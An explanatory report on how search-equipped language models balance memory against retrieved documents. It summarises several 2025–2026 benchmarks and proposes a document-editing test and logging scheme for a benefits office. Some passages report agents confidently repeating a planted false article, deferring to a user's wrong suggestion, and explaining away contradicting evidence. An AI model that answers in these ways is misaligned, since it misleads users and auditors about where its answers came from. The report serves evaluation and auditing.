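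Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a case in which two models searched the BrowseComp-Plus corpus with the same retriever. The question asked for a state's bird and gave clues about the state, including population growth of 2.1% and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. Kimi K2.6 tried one American state or capital after another until the clues fitted Idaho, and correctly answered mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 ran 37 searches and GLM 5.1 ran 38. GLM 5.1 first went wrong by misreading a clue, but both models had to supply the candidate places themselves because the clues named none.

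### Whether to search

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested whether commercial models from 2025 search when they need to. The test used 200 questions with widely known answers and 200 about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, dates the researchers believed were after the models' training data ended. One of the news questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. All the questions were multiple choice, with "not enough information" as an option.

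GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On another 90, it chose "not enough information", although it had a search tool. The researchers could not reliably interpret the other two models' search behavior.

The wording of the questions explains part of the good result. A time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", appeared in 58% of the news questions but in only one of the familiar ones. The researchers gave a model one point for each news question it searched for and answered correctly, and subtracted one for most of those it did not search for. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 without one. Unsuccessful searches also lower this average, so missed searches may not account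 for the whole gap.

A claimant who asks "Can I get the winter supplement?" gives no sign that the answer depends on recent information. If the eligibility limit changed last month, the model may answer from memory with the old figure instead of searching. Requiring a search first at least gives the model a document to use.

Models can also search too much. *SAAS* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for right answers learned to search even when its memory was sufficient, and increasingly kept searching after it had enough information. *AdaSearch* (2025), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, also describes excessive searching and attributes it to the models' difficulty in recognising the limits of their own knowledge. This mistake is less worrying for someone auditing a boundary, since it mostly wastes time and money.

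### Searching for a guess

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates whether search agents discover answers or mainly check answers they already have. The researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. On BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of every model's queries took that information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. Amani and colleagues found that the model's own knowledge played a much smaller role in everyday chat. BrowseComp questions describe things without naming them, so a searcher has to propose candidates, which probably explains the difference.

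Proposing candidates is often a good way to search, and it is how Kimi K2.6 reached Idaho. But a query containing a guess tends to return pages about the guess. If the savings limit has risen to £15,000 and the model searches for "winter supplement £10,000 limit", an outdated leaflet may match the query better than the corrected page.

The retriever can add its own bias, because an embedding model also learns facts in training. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers pairs of one-sentence passages that were identical except for the answer. For each pair, they measured how much more probability the underlying language model gave the familiar answer than the alternative. The larger this difference, the more the retriever tended to favour the passage with the familiar answer, with correlations ranging from 0.21 to 0.52.

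The researchers then put the familiar answer in a sentence about the wrong relationship, such as a person's birthplace when the question asked where they worked. The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for every retriever. Real passages are longer and give a retriever more information to use, so the effect could be smaller in practice. The effect also applies to fixed pipelines. One of the eight retrievers was the largest Qwen3 retriever, which many BrowseComp-Plus experiments use.

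### Taking the documents away

*LiveBrowseComp* tested how much models already knew by removing all search tools. Each model tried every question four times, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right (pass@4). Closed-book scores on BrowseComp ranged from 20.4% to 44.5%, and the average across four test sets and six models was 38.9%.

A model's score with search therefore doesn't show how much it found by searching. With search, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar scores on BrowseComp, 73.0% and 69.8%. But MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% from memory and gained 28.5 points from search, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points.

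The researchers next gave the models a search tool for BrowseComp-Plus but deleted every document that supported a correct answer, leaving the irrelevant and misleading ones in the index.

| Model | No search tools | Search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
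| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with none.

Even with the full corpus, the models often seemed to leave good evidence unused. The researchers counted supporting evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, the four reported models used between 24.7% and 32.2% of it. The measure may be too strict, since a model can use a document after those three rounds, or retrieve it again after already taking the information it needed.

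### Questions about recent facts

The researchers also built a benchmark of 335 questions that models should not be able to answer from memory. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They drew on databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and dropped widely reported events. In one question, the model must name a film about diaspora made by two companies, one of them named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero.

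Reviewers discarded a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. To check that the new questions were no harder than BrowseComp's, the researchers gave both sets to another group of people, who solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the average score over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT 5.4. The same models had scored 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The paper gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but in its table nine of the eleven models fell by 27 to 36 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 23 and DeepSeek v3.2 by 14.

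Losing the help of memory probably explains much of this drop, but the search engine may explain some of it. Obscure pages from the past three months are likely harder to find than old ones, and all the tests used a single search service. The similar human scores make it less likely that the new questions are simply harder, though people also use their memories when they search.

As with the new benchmark, a model has little memory of an organisation's private or local documents to guide its queries. The organisation's questions are usually much easier than the benchmark's, but a high score on older public questions is weak evidence that a model will search those documents well.

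### Two readings of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the fall to a failure to search properly. In this account, an agent guesses an answer from memory and searches to confirm it. When no document confirms the guess, the search misleads the agent, and it fails to give an answer that it could have given without searching.

The same scores could also mean that the agents let the documents override their memories, and that the scoring counted this as failure. An auditor would welcome that behavior, because a system with a working knowledge boundary should not give a remembered answer that the documents do not support.

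The instructions make the second reading plausible. The closed-book prompt told models to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain. The search prompt given to most models told them to cross-check sources, avoid unsupported speculation and answer once they had enough information. Counting the best of four attempts also favours guessing. If each of four independent guesses has a 7.3% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 26% of the time. The judge marked a reply without a definite answer as wrong, the same as a confident mistake.

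The readings are partly compatible, since a careful researcher may start from a hunch, look for support and drop the hunch when none turns up. What matters for the boundary is how the unsuccessful runs ended, and the average score doesn't reveal that. Suppose a model knew the right answer without search and failed to give it when the supporting documents were missing:

- If it replied that it could not find the answer, it respected the boundary.
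- If it took a wrong answer from a misleading document, the documents did override its memory, but the user was misled. An auditor could at least trace the error to a page.
- If it replaced the right answer with another unsupported guess, it was still answering from memory, and the search only made the answer worse.
- If the right answer never appeared in its reasoning or queries, the change of instructions may have mattered more than the documents.

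To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to use the same instructions with and without search, score single attempts, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. They would also need to check whether each model's closed-book answer appeared in its queries, and where its final answer came from. Replacing documents with ones that support a different answer would be a more direct test.

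In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool with a model that writes one document for each query, and controlled how often the documents were true, relevant and from a trustworthy-looking source. They ran 12 systems on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus and recorded right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. On many HotpotQA questions, agents gave the right answer from memory even when every document was false.

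That result counts against a general claim that documents override memory, but it concerns Wikipedia questions that models may know well, and the false documents contained severe errors that a model might notice. The systems were also fairly small: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Rousseau and colleagues assume that no model can answer BrowseComp-Plus from memory, but the closed-book scores above contradict this, at least for larger models with four attempts.

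The combined score gives full credit for any right answer, including one the model recalled from memory when all the documents were false, so an auditor should use the separate counts.

### One agent finds the documents and another doesn't

Liu and colleagues studied cases where the documents were available but only some agents found them. They ran six models on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same tools and retriever, and kept the full records of 4,919 runs. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

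The 2.2% may understate how often agents use memory to answer these questions. Three of the six models (GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) also appear in the table of closed-book scores, where they solved 22.5% to 25.5% of questions in four attempts. These models may not fall back on a remembered answer when a search fails, which would be consistent with agents rarely answering from memory. Alternatively, a model that remembers the answer could put it into a query and retrieve the gold document straight away. Its run would then count towards the 73.8%, leaving mainly the questions it could not guess in the 2.2%.

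Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their result cannot show whether a model searches well because it is skilled at writing queries or because it draws on prior knowledge. Checking whether the answer appeared in a query before the first gold document arrived would help distinguish the two. The result does show that finding the documents matters a great deal, whatever led the model to them. It also suggests that the low evidence-use rates in *LiveBrowseComp* do not mean that agents waste most of what they find.

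Searching more did not make up for poor queries. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, scored 74.1% with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b scored 38.0% with a median of 33. Chen and colleagues had found in 2025 that the models that searched most were generally the most accurate. Because these results conflict, the number of searches is not a dependable sign of quality. The six models retrieved between 52.0% and 78.7% of the gold documents on average, and Liu and colleagues attribute this spread to the queries because all six used the same retriever.

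Five of the six models each made more than half of their errors in runs that never retrieved a gold document. In most of those runs the agent found no evidence document, so it was probably searching around the wrong subject, as GLM 5.1 did in India. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, making 52.0% of its errors after it had retrieved a gold document. A builder needs to know which kind of error is more common, because better queries won't help a model that misuses what it finds.

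### Result order, dead ends and a wrong suggestion

When a question is about real facts, it is hard to tell whether a model followed its memory or a document. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by generating 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents. They then tested how ten models searched them. The models could not remember anything about these worlds, so the experiments measure how a starting point supplied by the researchers affects a search.

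The first experiment tested anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. In one world, the researchers asked who had directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first results page always contained a document naming Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and another naming Maren Morrow. The researchers changed only which document came first. Each agent had three tool calls, enough to run one search and open two documents.

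The second experiment tested whether agents abandon an unproductive path. The researchers inserted ten search steps into the agent's history. In one version the steps followed a dead end, and in the other they were equally long but neutral. The researchers then checked whether the agent's own searches reached the productive documents.

In the third, the user suggested a wrong answer and added, "I'm not sure — can you check?" The researchers compared the same question with and without the suggestion to look for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

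| Model | More wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Fewer changes of path after a dead end | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 points | 15.0 points | No detected effect |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | No detected effect |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | No effect | 21.5 |

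The order of results affected nine of the ten models, and the direction for the tenth was uncertain because of missing responses. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt, they detected an order effect in only one model. That comparison also removed the limit of three tool calls, which had kept agents from reading all the documents on both sides, so it doesn't show that searching itself causes the effect. But agents on the web also read only a few results, and the search provider decides which come first.

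Some models went wrong because they didn't open the right document. When the wrong document was listed first, Opus 5 never chose the wrong name in the 58 runs in which it opened the right one, but it did in 43% of the runs in which it didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 chose the wrong name in 66% of runs even after opening the right document.

Dead ends had an especially strong effect on Qwen3-Next. It found the productive path in every run without an inserted history, in 87% of runs with the neutral history, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Telling a model that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference, so the effect only partly resembles human sunk cost, in which people stick with a bad course because they have invested in it.

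When given a wrong suggestion, the two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve documents that contradicted it. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned such documents 55.5 percentage points less often. The model tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and the search tool, which matched words, returned pages containing that name. A remembered guess could narrow a search in the same way. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the contradicting documents but opened them less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 often opened them and still answered wrongly.

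An instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis helped some models and harmed others. It raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points and GLM-5's by 30.1, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened contradicting documents more often. Testing whether such an instruction helps therefore requires counting right answers as well as opened pages.

The wrong suggestions came from a user, so models may have followed them out of deference. When the models stated their own hypotheses before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. These results don't show how strongly real memory steers a search, because a model's hypotheses about a fictional world aren't based on facts it learned in training. A fact repeated many times in training might be harder to override.

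### When to stop

A guess from memory can also end a search too soon. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that agents finished a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few turns, and attributes this to agents confirming answers they already suspected. The cluster largely disappeared on the questions about recent facts. Stopping early saves money if the suspected answer is right. But if the benefits office's model remembers the £10,000 limit and stops once page 212 confirms it, it never reads about the inheritance exemption.

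*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how a document can have a similar effect. An early document that supports one conclusion may lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds counterevidence. Someone who reads only the finished report can't tell whether the results lacked counterevidence, the agent didn't open it, or the agent stopped too early.

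When an agent has no confirmed answer, it usually keeps searching too long. Liu and colleagues found that 77% to 94% of search steps produced no new evidence document. Unsuccessful runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, although they also found most of their evidence early. The researchers estimated that a limit of 20 searches would have kept at most 86% to 92% of each model's accuracy. Such a limit can control costs, but it won't make an agent question an answer it confirmed on its second search.

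### Separating memory from documents

Training usually rewards a correct answer regardless of where it came from. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the source visible. For each query, its harness retrieves documents and also puts the same query to the model separately, without the rest of the run in its context. It then gives the model both results, labelled by source. The model must state which source it relied on, and is rewarded when its answer matches that source.

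In their tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, a judge model found reasoning that wasn't based on the supplied information in about 4% of cases, compared with 16.0% for Search-R1, Jin and colleagues' system. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 37.2% to 41.4%. The method doesn't prevent the model from using its memory. The answer only has to match the declared source, so a model that got the same answer from memory and from search could still name the wrong source.

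An office that buys a finished model can't retrain it this way, but it can run each test question once without tools and save the answer. If the model later gives the same answer with search, and no page it opened supports that answer, the answer probably came from memory. If a page does support it, the office still can't tell whether the model found the answer there or already had it in memory and searched for a page to confirm it.

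## Testing whether new documents change the answers

A tester can find out whether an answer came from a page or from the model's memory by changing the page. If the benefits office edits page 212 to give a savings limit of £13,400 and the system then answers £13,400, the figure almost certainly came from the page. The 2020 index swap applied the same idea to a fixed pipeline. Model-directed search needs a longer test because the model may read many pages, and each one can affect what it looks for next.

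A reviewer cannot tell from a single run whether an agent would change its answer if the evidence changed. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prove this. For any recorded run, there could be two agents that behave identically on the original evidence, but when the evidence changes, one follows it and the other keeps its old answer. A reviewer who has only the original run must give both the same score.

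### Four versions of each question

The office should do this on a separate copy of its corpus, so that no claimant receives an invented rule.

1. Collect about 200 questions that each depend on one fact in the corpus, and check that the pages support the expected answers. Zhang and Li had to drop 4 of their 22 candidate questions because the data did not support the official answer. Ask "What is the savings limit?" and not "Can I get the supplement?", since a yes or no can match the edited page by luck.
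2. Run each question closed-book.
3. Run it with the true documents.
4. Delete every page that gives the answer, rebuild the index and run it again.
5. Restore the pages, replace the fact with a false one wherever it appears, rebuild the index and run it again.
6. Sort the answers into four groups: the original fact, the edited fact, no answer, and anything else.

The model and the instructions about guessing should stay the same throughout. Those instructions differed in *LiveBrowseComp*'s evidence-removal test. Running each version three times and keeping the most common outcome reduces the effect of chance.

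The false fact should be an invented value of the same type as the original, such as another sum of money. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which studies a different way to give models documents, makes two copies of each passage with a different invented value in each. If the answer changes with the copy, the passage must have caused the change.

The edit also has to cover everything the agent can see. Xiao and Yu note that titles and excerpts in search results can reveal information before an agent opens a page. In Zhang and Li's development runs, one agent detected an edit from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. Zhang and Li then passed every file, including the originals, through the same software.

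A useful fifth version includes a harmless edit, such as rewording a page without changing its facts. If answers change more often after this edit than between two runs on identical pages, something other than the facts is affecting the answers.

A judge model can score answers incorrectly if it relies on real-world facts instead of the invented ones. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) therefore instructs the judge to treat the edited answer as authoritative and ignore outside knowledge.

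With the harmless edit, the test takes 2,400 runs with search. At about 48 cents a question, the price calculated earlier for eight uncached searches, these runs cost roughly $1,150.

### The swap rate

The swap rate is the share of questions on which the answer follows the edited document:

S = (answers that give the edited fact) / (questions tested)

Suppose the office gets these results for its 200 questions:

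| Version | Original fact | Edited fact | No answer | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 70 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| True documents | 160 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Documents removed | 40 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| Documents edited | 36 | 132 | 20 | 12 |

The swap rate is 132/200, or 66%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

S ± 1.96 · √(S(1 − S)/n) = 0.66 ± 0.066

so the true rate is probably between 59% and 73%. Narrowing this to three points either way would take about 960 questions. If many of the questions depend on the same few pages, the results are not independent and the interval should be wider.

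When the swap rate is 66%, the other 34% of questions can include some where the system failed to find or understand the page, as well as some where the model resisted the edit. Such failures also occurred with the true documents, when the system answered only 160 questions correctly. If 128 of those 160 answers followed the edit, the swap rate among questions the system can handle is 80%, with an interval of 74% to 86%.

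The closed-book run shows where the remaining problem lies:

| | Followed the edit | Kept the original fact | No answer or something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knew the answer (70 questions) | 35 (50%) | 30 | 5 |
| Model did not (130 questions) | 97 (75%) | 6 | 27 |

The gap between 50% and 75% has an interval of roughly 11 to 39 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The system follows new documents less often when it can already give an older answer without them. The six original facts in the second row are also suspicious because the model couldn't give them without documents, so the office should look for pages that still contain them.

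### What the patterns mean

Each question has its own pattern across the four versions:

| Closed-book | True documents | Removed | Edited | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | No answer | Edited fact | The documents determine the answer |
| Right | Right | Original fact | Edited fact | Documents override memory, but memory fills gaps |
| Right | Right | Original fact | Original fact | Memory determines the answer, whatever the citation |
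| Right | Right | No answer | Original fact | The model rejected the edit, or found an unedited page |
| Wrong | Right | Original fact | Original fact | The original fact is still somewhere in the corpus |
| Either | Wrong | Any | Any | Search or reading failed, so the question reveals little about memory |

A system is replaceable in the strict sense when most questions follow the pattern in the top row. The pattern in the second row is acceptable if the office mainly wants corrections to take effect, but not if the office deletes pages to stop the system from answering.

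Zhang and Li ran the closest published equivalent of this test, using scientific data files instead of web pages. Their main questions were 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. They removed the evidence for each answer or reversed it so that it supported another option, and used a statistic chosen in advance to check that each edit had worked. Their per-question measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts an answer only if it passes three tests:

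EGA = Pr[right on the original data, and changes or reports a problem when the evidence is gone, and follows the reversed evidence]

The agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". Open questions avoid this kind of elimination, which is a good reason for the office to use them. Eighteen questions are too few for precise percentages, but the gap between 95% and 41% is large.

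### One edit can redirect a whole search

A document can affect an agent's answer by changing what the agent searches for next. A simpler test, which puts the question and one edited passage in a prompt and asks for an answer, would miss documents that matter in this way.

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but did not mention her party. The passage doesn't answer the question, but the agent used the name from it in the query that found her party.

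To measure such effects, they ran a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with at most four searches per question and ten paragraphs shown per search. For each document the agent had read, they deleted it from that one list of results and replayed the run from there, keeping the earlier steps the same. They then compared the two runs:

- Δ_answer = F1(original) − F1(replay), where F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference
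- Δ_query = NDCG@10(original next query) − NDCG@10(replayed next query)
- Δ_effort = turns in the replay − turns in the original

A positive number means the document helped. The researchers rescaled the three differences and added them up. Across 23,322 deletions, the median effect was zero on every measure, but about 37% of the deletions made the run worse overall.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also measured how much each document helped a model that read only that document. This was almost unrelated to the document's effect on the run, with a rank correlation of −0.026. About 36% of the documents helped the run but didn't help the model that read them alone. They warn against treating this as a separate discovery, because only 3.3% of documents helped that model at all, so nearly every document that helped the run had to fall into this group. When they judged usefulness by search scores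 instead, the share was 27%.

Some of these effects may be random, since almost any change to a prompt can alter a run. The researchers tested only deletions, so they can't say how often a harmless change, such as reordering two results, would have had as large an effect. On average, the answers were slightly better after a deletion.

Some evidence also suggests that documents influence the next query. Names concentrated in the relevant documents appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. The count apparently includes names already in the question, which would widen the gap.

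Each run of the swap test therefore has to start from the beginning with the edit in place, and the tester has to work out what else the edit affects. If the office changed the sixth governor's name to an invented one, the agent would search for that person and find nothing. The result would look like a failure to follow the edit, even though the agent had used the new name. The tester should either change the last fact in the chain (the party) or write the missing page about the invented governor.

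Unedited pages cause the opposite problem, because an agent that runs several searches has several chances to find an outdated figure. For example, page 212 may now say £13,400 while an old leaflet still says £10,000. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites an experiment called HoH in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the search also returned the current ones. Staff can find every copy of a figure in 500 pages, but probably not in a collection the size of ClimbMix.

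One solution is to replace the names of real people and places with invented ones. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two parallel corpora with matching tasks, one with each set of names. The renamed corpus is internally consistent, and the difference in scores indicates how much the model's memory helped. But the model has no memory of the invented world, so this doesn't test whether a document can override information the model learned in training.

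The timing of a contradiction also matters. *DeepRewind* (2026) planted supportive, distracting or contradictory evidence at the start of research runs with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. All three kinds made the results worse, and contradictory evidence did the most harm.

### Making the documents worse

*DeepStress*, the test by Rousseau and colleagues in which a model writes the search results, measures the effect of worse documents rather than different ones. The researchers varied the documents' trustworthiness, relevance and truth one at a time, setting the share of good documents to 0%, 50% or 100%. They did 33,600 runs in total. Untrustworthy documents had the address of a known misleading site and were written like clickbait, but their facts were correct.

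The table gives the percentage of right answers, then wrong answers, when all the documents had the stated fault. It combines HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

| System | No fault | Untrustworthy | Irrelevant | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 81.0 / 12.0 | 68.0 / 11.5 | 31.2 / 23.2 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 63.2 / 3.8 | 33.0 / 4.0 | 24.0 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 8.2 |
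| Search-R1 (7B) | 80.2 / 19.5 | 79.0 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 79.2 | 10.5 / 89.5 |

The remaining runs mostly ended without an answer. At high effort, GPT-5 mini reached the limit of 100 searches in 32% of runs with good documents and 70% of runs with irrelevant ones. Search-R1 nearly always answered, even when it had read nothing relevant. Its accuracy barely changed when the sources looked disreputable, which suggests that it largely ignored where claims came from.

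Supplying irrelevant documents is similar to the removal step in the swap test, and Search-R1's 79.2% is a good reason to report wrong answers and refusals in separate columns. False documents are a poor substitute for the editing step because the simulator wrote each one separately, so they could contradict each other, and many were absurd. One described Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer who invented the rules of the fugue.

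On HotpotQA, GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered about 66% of questions correctly with no search tool and 60% when every document was false. The false documents lowered its accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, but a consistent, plausible edit might well have had more influence.

### When documents override memory

Agents are much more likely to follow new evidence when the model has no competing memory. On ten of Zhang and Li's gene questions, agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs. Hiding the genes' names, so that the agents couldn't recall what each gene normally does, raised the figure to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data correctly, and much of their resistance to it came from what they already knew.

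The way a document contradicts a model's answer also affects whether the model updates it. *BlindToChange* describes a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues that used real corrective documents instead of artificial ones. Models kept their wrong answers less often than earlier research had suggested, but were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared in the text. A page that says "the limit, formerly £10,000, is now £15,000" might therefore work less well than one that gives only the new figure, and the office can test both wordings.

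Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied agents with search and other tools. They identified facts that each model stated consistently, then supplied two passages that contradicted each other, one supporting the model's belief. In a control version, both passages agreed with the truth. Accuracy was between 39% and 65% in the control version and between 3% and 6.5% when the passages contradicted each other. These figures don't show which passage the agents followed. The scoring compared strings of text, so it may have rejected replies that mentioned both answers. The low control scores suggest that it also rejected some correct answers.

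Conflicts that arose during longer tasks had less consistent effects. The researchers compared questions on which a model was confidently wrong before searching with questions on which it was right or had no firm belief. GPT-5, running in the OpenHands harness, was about equally accurate on both groups in BrowseComp (29.4% and 28.3%). On MoNaCo, another set of multi-step questions, its accuracy was 30.1% for the confidently wrong group and 50.2% for the other. The two groups contained different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the MoNaCo gap. The BrowseComp result suggests that a confident wrong belief doesn't always make a search less accurate.

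Agents mostly mentioned the conflicting answers in the first tenth of a run, and some then gave a wrong final answer without any sign of doubt. A tester who reads only the answers would miss that the agent had noticed the conflict.

### Following a false document

One objection to the swap rate is that a model can score higher by repeating something false. A careful researcher who knew the savings limit was £10,000 would question a page that gave it as £13,400.

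*DRNOISE* (2026) shows how serious this weakness can be. Its 100 tasks use invented business records added to the BrowseComp-Plus corpus. In one task, an agent must find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records each lead to Brindle Components, but no single document states the answer. The researchers then added one trade-magazine article that named Orison Fabrication.

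| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that became the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

Some agents had already found records that disproved the article and still repeated its claim. Telling them to verify their answers helped but did not solve the problem. The companies were invented, so the models had no memories of them and the conflict was between documents. These agents favored a short, direct statement over a larger body of evidence that they had to piece together.

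Relying on memory can also improve accuracy. *CoCoA* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gets one answer from the model's memory and another from retrieved passages, then has the model weigh them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, memory alone beat standard retrieval on two of four question sets, and the combination beat both on all four. Such a system would probably do badly on a swap test, because it is designed to use memory as well as the retrieved passages.

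A model can't distinguish a tester's edit from a real change in the law, because both contradict what it learned in training. If it rejects the invented £13,400, it may also reject a real increase to £15,000. The office has made its staff responsible for the pages, and the swap test checks whether the model's answers follow what staff put there. If the figure on the page conflicts with an older one, the model can give the page's figure and mention the difference. The scorer should count that as following the document.

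This reply is convincing only when someone is responsible for the whole corpus. On the open web, where anyone can publish a page, a system that follows its documents this closely is easy to mislead. The office should therefore add a version modelled on *DRNOISE*, in which the approved pages stay unchanged and one less authoritative page contradicts them. A good system would follow a consistent edit to the official pages but ignore a single contradicting page from a weaker source. A model that accepts whatever it read last could get a high swap rate but would fail this second test.

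### Why the live web can't take the full test

The office can't delete or edit other people's pages, and publishing false pages could mislead readers. Blocking the site that supplied an answer removes one source, but other sites may repeat the fact. The pages and the search engine's ranking can also change between runs, so the test might not be what caused a different answer.

A developer whose own harness runs the searches can do a partial test by replacing "£10,000" with "£13,400" in every result before the model reads it. This misses figures inside images and other wordings, such as "ten thousand pounds", and the search engine still ranks the original pages. Even this test is difficult with a hosted search tool, because the results reach the model on the provider's servers.

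Testers can save the pages from earlier runs and edit the copies so that changes on the live web don't affect the test. But an edited page may lead the agent to make a query that wasn't made in any earlier run. The saved collection has no results for that query, so the tester can't tell whether the live web would have confirmed or contradicted the edit.

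## Recording a run so that it can be checked and repeated

Suppose the benefits office's chat service refuses a claimant the winter supplement in March. In October she complains that the service should not have counted £12,000 she had just inherited. By then, staff have edited several pages and the provider has replaced the model, so asking the question again would reveal little about the old answer. The office can explain the refusal only if the harness saved the run.

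### What to save

To reconstruct an answer, an auditor needs:

- the question, the full instructions, the exact versions of the model, harness and search tool, any domain lists, and the limits on time and searches
- every query as the harness sent it, with the time, including failed and repeated attempts
- every result in its original order, with the excerpt the model saw, even if the model never opened the page
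- every page the model opened, with its final address and the time of retrieval
- the text that reached the model, and the filter or summary that produced it
- the answer, with each citation linked to the saved copy of the page

Google's deep-research agent cites redirect addresses. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) had to follow these redirects to find the real sources. A harness should follow them during the run, while they still work.

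A page and the text the model reads from it can be very different. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a harness that scores each part of a page against the task and passes only the best parts to the model. This reduced the text from 6.2 million characters per case to 326,000. An auditor who had only the full pages would think the agents had read about 19 times as much as they did. Storing both versions takes little disk space. Even at 6.2 million characters per question, the full pages for 10,000 questions would take up about 62 gigabytes before compression.

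Here is a short, invented record of the March run:

| Time | Event | What the harness saved |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Start | Question: "I've just inherited £12,000. Can I get the winter supplement?" Model version, harness 3.2, instructions 14, index of 3 March, limit of 8 searches |
| 09:14:05 | Search 1 | "winter supplement savings limit"; pages 212, 88, 214, 31, 90 |
| 09:14:09 | Open page 212 | Full text, 3,900 characters; text delivered to the model, 820 characters |
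| 09:14:15 | Search 2 | "exemptions from savings limits"; pages 340, 212, 17, 96, 341 |
| 09:14:19 | Open page 340 | Full text, 6,100 characters; text delivered, none; filter: keep paragraphs containing "winter supplement" |
| 09:14:26 | Answer | Refusal, citing page 212 |

The second search found page 340, which has the inheritance exemption, but the filter removed its text. If the office had only the answer and its citation, it would probably blame the retriever.

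### What hosted search tools return

When the provider runs the search, the developer can save only what the provider sends back.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Returned "usually (but not always)" | Returned by default |
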